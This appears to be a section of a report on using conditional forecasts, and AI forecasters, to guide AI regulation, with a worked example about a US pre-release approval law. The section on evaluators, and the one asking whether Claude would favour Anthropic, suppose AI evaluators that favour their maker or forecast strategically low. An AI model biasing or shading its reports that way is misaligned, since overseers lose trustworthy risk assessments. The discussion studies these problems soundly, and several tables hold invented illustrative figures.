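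1. A government agency or an outside body builds several evaluators from different companies' models, without telling developers which ones it uses.
2. The evaluators get read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They work in secure environments with no outgoing internet connection.
3. Each evaluator independently forecasts specific harms over the next one, three, six and twelve months, assuming that the developer continues with its plans. One forecast might be the chance of a biological disaster if the developer deploys a certain model.
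4. Regulators see how the probabilities change over time, along with sealed explanations.
5. If a probability gets too high, the developer has to pause while people carry out an audit. It can resume once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed low for a fixed period.

Abaluck doesn't set a general threshold, but he considers a 10% chance of human extinction within a year high enough for immediate action.

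He wants regulators to validate the evaluators before relying on them. Regulators would first test the evaluators' forecasts of things that happen often, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and changes in a company's value after a release. They would then test forecasts of developments closer to a catastrophe, including minor biosecurity failures and how well models persuade people or speed up AI research. For example, evaluators could try to predict how much faster future models will make a small training program run. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made one run about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. At both stages, the evaluators would have to beat markets or superforecasters on the same questions.

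In Abaluck's own analysis of ForecastBench, the best models were about as accurate as the public's median forecast and less accurate than superforecasters. The results published since then are more favourable, but they don't test whether a model can use a developer's private records to predict a disaster.

His proposal would also make the most alarming forecasts impossible to score. If an evaluator gives a high chance of disaster given deployment, the regulator stops the deployment and the condition never occurs, so only reassuring forecasts would build up a track record. An evaluator might also give a low figure because it expects the regulator to block any dangerous model, which is the selection problem from the coin market. The condition should therefore specify deployment on the current plan, whatever the regulator would decide.

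Abaluck concedes that regulators also need counterfactual forecasts, which estimate how the risk would change if they acted. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% if a developer releases its model. If a rival has already released a similar model, blocking the release might reduce the chance only to 1.8%. If nobody else has one, blocking it might reduce the chance to 0.5%. The 2% forecast is the same in both cases, but the argument for blocking the release is much stronger in the second. Abaluck thinks conditional forecasts can show that some action is needed, but not which action.

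Alexander suggests building causal forecasts from many conditional ones by adding common causes as further conditions. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which a model could forecast at a modest cost. Someone would still have to choose the right factors, and Alexander knows of no studies of how well this works.

### Old answers and shared mistakes

Thousands of old questions whose conditions came true would provide the quickest test of conditional forecasts, but a model may have seen the answers in training or may find them in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats claims that models beat superforecasters on past questions as inconclusive for this reason. Even a model that hasn't seen the answers can have an advantage if it was trained closer to the date of a question because, as FutureSearch notes, it knows more of the recent news and can search more effectively.

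ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this problem by using questions about future events, but their results take time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

Forecasts from several models aren't necessarily independent. In the study of Polymarket questions from the first section, Li and colleagues measured how much six models tended to make large errors on the same questions. The correlation was 0.42 for questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.62 for those that resolved from the end of June 2025, whose answers the models were less likely to have seen in training. Some overlap is inevitable, because every forecaster scores badly on a surprising result. Four of the six models also came from the same developer, Anthropic.

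As a rough illustration, averaging five forecasts with independent errors reduces the variance of the error by 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.62, averaging reduces it by only 30%. Abaluck's plan to use models from different companies should help, but those companies train on much of the same text.

### Rare events and AI itself

Suppose an evaluator gives a 1% chance to events that really have a 2% chance. A regulator would need about 800 independent results to have a good chance of noticing the error. AI disasters will never provide that many, so the regulator would have to assume that skill at forecasting release dates carries over to forecasting catastrophes.

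That assumption fits AI poorly. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He says, for example, that this summer they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, in 2026. One forecast is weak evidence, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that models could also underestimate the chance of the conditions that matter most.

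### Would Claude favour Anthropic?

A model that forecasts which developer will lead in AI is also forecasting how well its own maker will do. Its training could make it overestimate that company's chances or the quality of its safety work. The accuracy results above don't measure this bias, because an overall score combines questions about AI developers with questions on other topics.

Models respond to the names of AI systems. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) tested how often models could pick the higher-scoring of two systems. The models ranked most pairs correctly, and Claude's ability to do so came almost entirely from the systems' names. The models did less well on systems released after their training data ended. These results are evidence of useful knowledge rather than favouritism, but they mean a name alone can change a forecast.

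A researcher could look for favouritism by asking models from several developers the same question. These figures are invented:

| Forecaster | Anthropic leads | OpenAI leads | Google leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46% | 30% | 24% |
| GPT | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| Gemini | 38% | 30% | 32% |

Each model gives its own maker 8 points more than the other two models do. This could be bias, or each model could have more information about its maker's products. To tell the difference, the researcher would need to check, across many resolved questions, whether each model overestimated its maker more than the other two models did. She could also attach different companies' names to the same invented safety record and see whether the forecast risk changed.

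Averaging the three models' forecasts would treat their makers fairly equally, but it could understate the chances of a company with no model on the panel, such as Moonshot. Abaluck's evaluators raise a harder problem, because Claude may be too lenient if it evaluates Anthropic, and a high forecast from Claude about OpenAI could force Anthropic's rival to pause. Abaluck also warns that Anthropic might be able to reconstruct OpenAI's code from such an evaluation unless the evaluator runs in a secure environment.

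## How could a credible set of questions be built?

Suppose a foundation wants to know how likely the US is to require government approval before developers release their most capable AI models, known as frontier models. It also wants to know how that likelihood depends on events in 2027. It picks three conditions: Anthropic leads at the end of the year, a large technology company takes over an independent AI developer, and an AI incident causes serious harm. In this example, the bills and past disasters are real, but the panel, the market and their forecasts are invented.

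### A law that requires approval

The outcome is the hardest part to write, because the US already has several measures that resemble an approval law. In June 2026, an order from President Trump created a 30-day review window for new models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that it was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) described the administration's approach as a de facto licensing system. A forecaster who counts that system could put the chance of required approval at 100%, while one who counts only an Act of Congress might say 12%.

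Some bills in Congress are also near misses. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. Only one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. If the government does nothing, a developer that needs approval has to wait, while one subject only to the blocking power can release its model.

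The foundation could therefore define the outcome as follows: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, a federal bill becomes law that makes it illegal to release at least some AI models to the public until a federal agency has approved them." It should publish examples alongside the definition:

| Measure | Would it count? |
|---|---|
| The voluntary review window from June 2026 | No |
| The testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 | No, it is voluntary |
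| De facto licensing by the administration | No, Congress hasn't passed it |
| The FRONTIER Act, if it became law | No, it gives a power to block |
| The SAFE AI Act, if it became law | No, unless the final text makes developers wait for a decision |
| The MONITOR Act, if it became law | Yes |

The White House hadn't published its August framework when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so no one could have settled a question that depended on the framework's contents.

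The definition counts the date when a bill becomes law rather than when it takes effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so a similar law signed in July 2028 wouldn't apply until 2030. The definition also doesn't name a bill, because bills lapse when a Congress ends. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to his news release on Targeted News Service, but he would have to introduce it again after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

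A starting forecast of 12% seems reasonable. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government block models and let companies challenge those decisions in court. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Support for some kind of law is growing, but requiring approval before release would go further than what the negotiators were discussing.

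### Writing the conditions

**Leadership.** The condition is that Anthropic has the top model on Artificial Analysis' overall index at noon Eastern Time on 31 December 2027. In the other branches, the top model belongs to OpenAI, Google or "any other company". A longer list of companies wouldn't necessarily help. 商傳媒 reported that three of the nine companies in Kalshi's contract on the best coding model (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu) had no bids in August.

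Companies can tie on this index, as three did for third place in October 2026. The foundation could break a tie by choosing the model that the public could use first. Another market, whose rules appear in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, breaks ties alphabetically, but alphabetical order has nothing to do with AI policy.

The index might also be offline when the question is due to be resolved. Polymarket's rules for its end-of-2026 market keep the market open until the leaderboard returns, and use "another resolution source" if it never does. But if first place changes once a month on average, there is a nearly 40% chance that it will change at least once during a two-week wait. It would be better to use the latest archived copy from the previous week. If there is none, the question could use Arena's ranking with style control, and if that is also unavailable, a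 panel of three judges whom the foundation names in advance. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, calls such a panel a "resolution council" and uses it for questions that no published source can settle.

The rules should cover suspended models too. After the US government's restrictions in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July. If a suspended model couldn't count as the leader, government action on AI would change who met the condition. The foundation could count any model that the public has been able to use for at least one day.

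**Merger.** The condition is that, during 2027, a publicly traded company signs a binding agreement to take control of a privately owned "leading lab". *AI safety forecasting questions* defines a leading lab as one that, in the past two years, has trained a model using at least 1% as much computation as the largest training run so far. "Control" could mean holding a majority of the votes, or both licensing the lab's models and hiring over half of its researchers.

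The foundation should classify each company as public or private as of the day the question opens. In November 2026, Anthropic was still waiting to go public. If it did so in early 2027 and another company then bought it, a rule that checked its status on the day of the deal would exclude a very important merger.

**Incident.** The condition is that an AI system causes an incident in 2027 that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 million in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute used this threshold in its LEAP surveys, so the new forecasts can be compared with an existing one.

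The incident in the question has to be new, because the incidents of summer 2026 have already influenced Congress. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in a letter that cited the summer's incidents as a reason for binding rules. Forecasters should include these developments in their overall forecast of whether a law will pass, then estimate how much a much more harmful incident would add to that probability.

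### Finding and fixing a contradiction

The foundation recruits 30 panellists. They estimate the chance that each company leads, the chance that it leads and a law passes, and the overall chance of a law. Their median answers in the first round don't fit together, so the foundation asks for a second round:

| Leader | Chance of leading | Leads and a law passes, first round | Leads and a law passes, second round | Chance of a law if it leads, second round |
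|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 7% | 4.9% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 5% | 3.3% | 11% |
| Google | 25% | 4% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Any other company | 10% | 3% | 2.3% | 23% |
| Total | 100% | 19% | 13% | |
| Overall forecast of a law | | 12% | 13% | |

Exactly one company will lead, so the four joint forecasts should add up to the overall forecast. In the first round, they added up to 19%, while the overall forecast was 12%.

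If the foundation multiplied each joint forecast by 12/19, it would be assuming that the 12% was right. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* recommends treating an inconsistency as information, because thinking about a condition may have changed the forecaster's mind. So the foundation asks the panellists to explain their answers. In their joint forecasts, nine had counted laws that only let the government block models, but they had left those laws out of their overall forecasts. A few others had thought of ways a law could pass that they had missed at first.

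The foundation repeats the definition next to every question and asks again. The joint forecasts fall to a total of 13%, and the overall forecast rises to match. Rescaling would have given similar answers for the three named companies, but it would have put the chance of a law if another company led at 19% rather than 23%.

For the merger, the panel should give the conditional forecast directly, because a small error in the joint forecast would too heavily distort a conditional forecast calculated from it. Suppose the panel gives the merger a 4% chance, and gives a law a 13% chance overall and a 15% chance if the merger happens. The chance of both is then 0.6%, and the chance of a law if the merger doesn't happen is 12.4/96, or 12.9%.

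The panel also needs to know which merger to imagine. *AI safety forecasting questions* discusses a similar choice for questions about future models. Forecasters can assume a typical scenario, or they can average over all the scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is. Assuming a typical scenario is easier, but each forecaster will imagine a different one. Averaging is harder but gives everyone the same question, so the foundation should use it.

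### Asking about the pace of progress

In these forecasts, a law is slightly more likely if Anthropic leads than if Google does. Anthropic's lead and a law may have a common cause, most likely the pace of AI progress. The foundation should ask about that pace before anyone concludes that Anthropic's lead would help cause a law. It could ask whether the longest time horizon that METR has published for any model will at least quadruple in the first half of 2027. The answer will be known well before the year's final ranking.

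Suppose the panel gives this "fast" progress a 60% chance if Anthropic ends up leading and a 30% chance if Google does:

| | Fast | Slow | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a law if Anthropic leads | 18% | 8% | 14% |
| Chance of a law if Google leads | 17% | 7% | 10% |

At either pace, the gap between the companies is only one percentage point. The other three points arise because Anthropic is more likely to lead if progress is fast.

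The foundation might have chosen the wrong common cause, so it should ask panellists to suggest others. Language models could also help suggest some. At a forecasting conference in 2023, half the people in a session wrote questions that might help answer a harder one, and the other half judged how informative they were. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* reports that questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an old model even then, scored better on average than the participants' questions. This was one small session, but asking a current model for 50 suggestions costs almost nothing.

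### A market for leadership

The foundation can use different methods for different conditions. Leadership is the condition best suited to a subsidised market, because one branch has to occur, traders can use the same stake in every branch, and three of the four branches are likely enough to be worth researching.

A panel would cost far less than a useful subsidy. Thirty people working four hours each, at the $100 an hour that the Forecasting Research Institute paid experts, would cost $12,000. But the panel's answers would soon be out of date, because first place can change hands several times in a few months. Traders can respond to a new model within minutes. The foundation could start the market at the panel's forecasts, so that it doesn't pay traders to correct obviously unrealistic opening prices.

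### A panel for the merger

A market on what would follow the merger would have a 96% chance of refunding every bet, so a paid panel makes more sense. The panel should include people who know competition law, because the chance of a deal depends partly on whether the companies expect regulators to allow it.

If the target's shares are publicly traded, their price can provide a second estimate once a buyer makes an offer:

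chance of the deal = (current price − price without the deal) / (offer price − price without the deal)

Suppose the shares cost $70 before a buyer offers $100, and then rise to $91. The implied chance that the deal goes through is 21/30, or 70%. But if good news about AI would have raised the shares to $80 without the offer, the implied chance is only 11/20, or 55%.

This method would become useful only if a target such as Anthropic went public and then received a bid, because every possible target in this example starts out privately owned. It also gives only the chance of the merger, so the panel would still have to forecast whether a law would follow.

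### Grading incidents and comparing older disasters

A panel is also the best choice for the incident, since the condition has only about a 5% chance of being met. But "at least 50 deaths or $100 million in damage" covers everything from a costly software failure to a catastrophe. Asking about several grades of incident makes the panellists' assumptions clearer. They forecast the worst incident of 2027, using the higher grade if deaths and damage point to different ones:

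| Worst AI incident in 2027 | Chance | Chance of a law if it happens | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths and under $10 million in damage | 75% | 11% | 8.25% |
| 1 to 49 deaths, or $10 million to $100 million | 20% | 16% | 3.20% |
| 50 to 999 deaths, or $100 million to $10 billion | 4.5% | 28% | 1.26% |
| At least 1,000 deaths, or over $10 billion | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.96% |

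The last two grades meet the condition. Together they have a 5% chance, and if one of them happens, the chance of a law is about 30%. The total also matches the overall forecast of 13%, which is another check.

The 5% is close to what LEAP's experts believed. Their answers implied a 31% chance of such a disaster by the end of 2035, or about 4% a year if the risk stays constant.

For the 30%, the foundation can look at how Congress responded to disasters in other industries:

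| Disaster | Harm | Response by Congress | New approval requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, a toxic medicine, 1937 | Over 100 deaths | Drug safety law after 8 months | Not quite |
| Thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, 1961 | Thousands of babies, mostly outside the US | Stricter drug law after 11 months | Yes |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Thousands of deaths in India | Chemical disclosure law after 22 months | No |
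| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 | 11 deaths and billions of dollars in damage | No major drilling safety law within two years | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | Aircraft certification law 21 months after the second crash | No, aircraft already needed approval |

The two drug laws show why the definition of the outcome has to be precise. Under the 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could sell the drug after 60 days if the regulator didn't object. The 1962 law made companies wait for approval, so only that law would count under the foundation's definition.

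One in five is somewhat lower than the panel's 30%, but it is probably still too high as a general rate, because these disasters are famous partly for the laws that followed them. A proper comparison would start with every disaster above the threshold, including those that Congress ignored.

Congress might also respond more strongly to an AI incident because it already has several AI bills to work from, just as senators were already working on both drug laws before the disasters that helped to pass them. But an incident in December 2027 would leave only about a year for a law to pass, which was enough for the drug laws but not for the laws after Bhopal and the 737 MAX crashes. Given all this, the panel might lower its forecast to 25%. It would then have to raise the forecast for futures without a serious incident from 12.1% to 12.4% to keep the overall figure at 13%.

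### Publishing the results

Each forecast needs a range and an indication of how much work or money is behind it. With the panel's revised figure for the incident, the foundation might publish:

| Condition | Chance of a law | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | 14% | 11% to 18% | Market with $400,000 of trading |
| The merger happens | 15% | 6% to 28% | 30 panellists |
| A serious incident happens | 25% | 10% to 50% | 30 panellists |
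| None assumed | 13% | 6% to 22% | 30 panellists |

The market's range reflects its spreads. In this example, the price of a contract on Anthropic leading could be wrong by 1.5 cents and the joint price by 1 cent. The panel's ranges cover the middle 80% of answers. The market's range therefore measures the cost of trading, while the panel's ranges measure disagreement, so the market's narrower range doesn't mean its forecast is more accurate. The foundation should say this next to the table and publish the full rules, the date of each forecast and the first-round answers.

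### How many results would it take to judge the forecasts?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, and a critic thinks the true chance is 30%. The simplest test is to choose a cut-off between the two figures and check whether the share of events that happen is above or below it.

If n independent events each have a 20% chance, the share that happen has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), or 0.4/√n. If the chance is 30%, the standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), or about 0.458/√n. To limit the chance of a wrong verdict to 5% in either case, the cut-off has to be 1.645 standard deviations from both figures:

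0.2 + 1.645 × 0.4/√n = 0.3 − 1.645 × 0.458/√n

Solving this gives √n = 1.645 × 0.858 / 0.1, or about 14.1, so n is about 200. The cut-off is just under 25%, so the evidence favours the forecaster if 49 or fewer of the 200 events happen and the critic if 50 or more do. Accepting a 20% chance of missing the error when the critic is right would reduce n to about 110. The earlier figure for telling 30% from 40%, about 400, is higher because it was based on a stricter standard and because results are noisier when chances are closer to 50%.

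Large platforms can collect 200 results for forecasts close to 20% using ordinary questions. Wilson and Bash report that Metaculus gave forecasting bots 424 questions in the first quarter of 2025, and that ten professional forecasters answered 100 of them. At that pace, if one in four forecasts were close to 20%, the bots would need about six months to produce 200 such results, and the professionals would need two years.

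The constructed set will never get close, because only one leadership branch, one question from the merger pair and one from the incident pair will receive scores, and all three scores will depend on whether the same law passes.

### Building a record month by month

Monthly questions about leadership could produce a record much sooner. Polymarket has run them for almost two years. According to Mousterou (2025), its traders on 3 January 2025 gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of leading Arena at the end of the month, ChatGPT 13%, and "Other" 2%. Similar markets followed for December 2025 and June 2026.

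A platform could add a conditional question for each possible leader, such as "If Google leads at the end of January, will another company lead at the end of February?" One of these conditions is met every month, so each follow-up question produces 12 scores a year, and five would produce 60. Other follow-up questions could cover whether the leader will raise its prices, or whether a rival will release a new flagship model within 30 days.

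Results from the same month will often have a common cause, such as a major release. If their correlation is 0.2, each year's 60 results are worth only about 33 independent ones, so it would take six years to collect the equivalent of 200 independent results, even if every forecast were close to 20%. Using separate leaderboards for coding, images and video would help, as long as different companies tend to lead them. The platform would also have to keep the same rules throughout, whereas Polymarket has changed its rules on style control.

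A good monthly record would show that forecasters understand how the leader affects the next few weeks of competition, but it would be weaker evidence that they can predict what Congress will do a year later.

### Sets that platforms have already run

The closest existing set is a series that McCaslin and colleagues opened on Metaculus in August 2024, based on their research into informative questions. Its shared outcome is whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Forecasters also answer four questions about earlier warning signs, and a conditional pair linking each sign to that outcome. These forecasts are enough to check whether the community's probabilities are consistent with each other, though Metaculus doesn't require them to be. The series runs until 2100. Metaculus' Conditional Cup was larger and resolved much faster, but nobody seems to have published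 what it showed.

Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes how the AI safety start-up used play-money markets on Manifold to choose three of nine research projects. Traders forecast five results for each project, including whether it would produce a paper and, if so, whether a leading conference would accept it. Geodesic chose the projects with the highest average forecasts and voided the markets on the other six.

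A commenter noticed that this could reward the wrong project. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and any paper has a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of receiving ten citations. Project B has only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would certainly achieve both. Adding up the forecasts gives 180 for A and 220 for B, so B wins even though its chance of an accepted paper is 20%, compared with 40% for A. Geodesic agreed that the joint chances made more sense, but kept the simpler sum because it expected most projects to produce a paper.

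The foundation could make a similar mistake if it looked only at the conditional forecasts. A law is most likely after a serious incident, at 25%, so the foundation might prepare mainly for that case. But the chance of an incident followed by a law is only about 1.3%, while the chance that Anthropic leads and a law passes is 4.9%. If a law does pass, there is about a 90% chance that it will pass without a serious AI incident in 2027.
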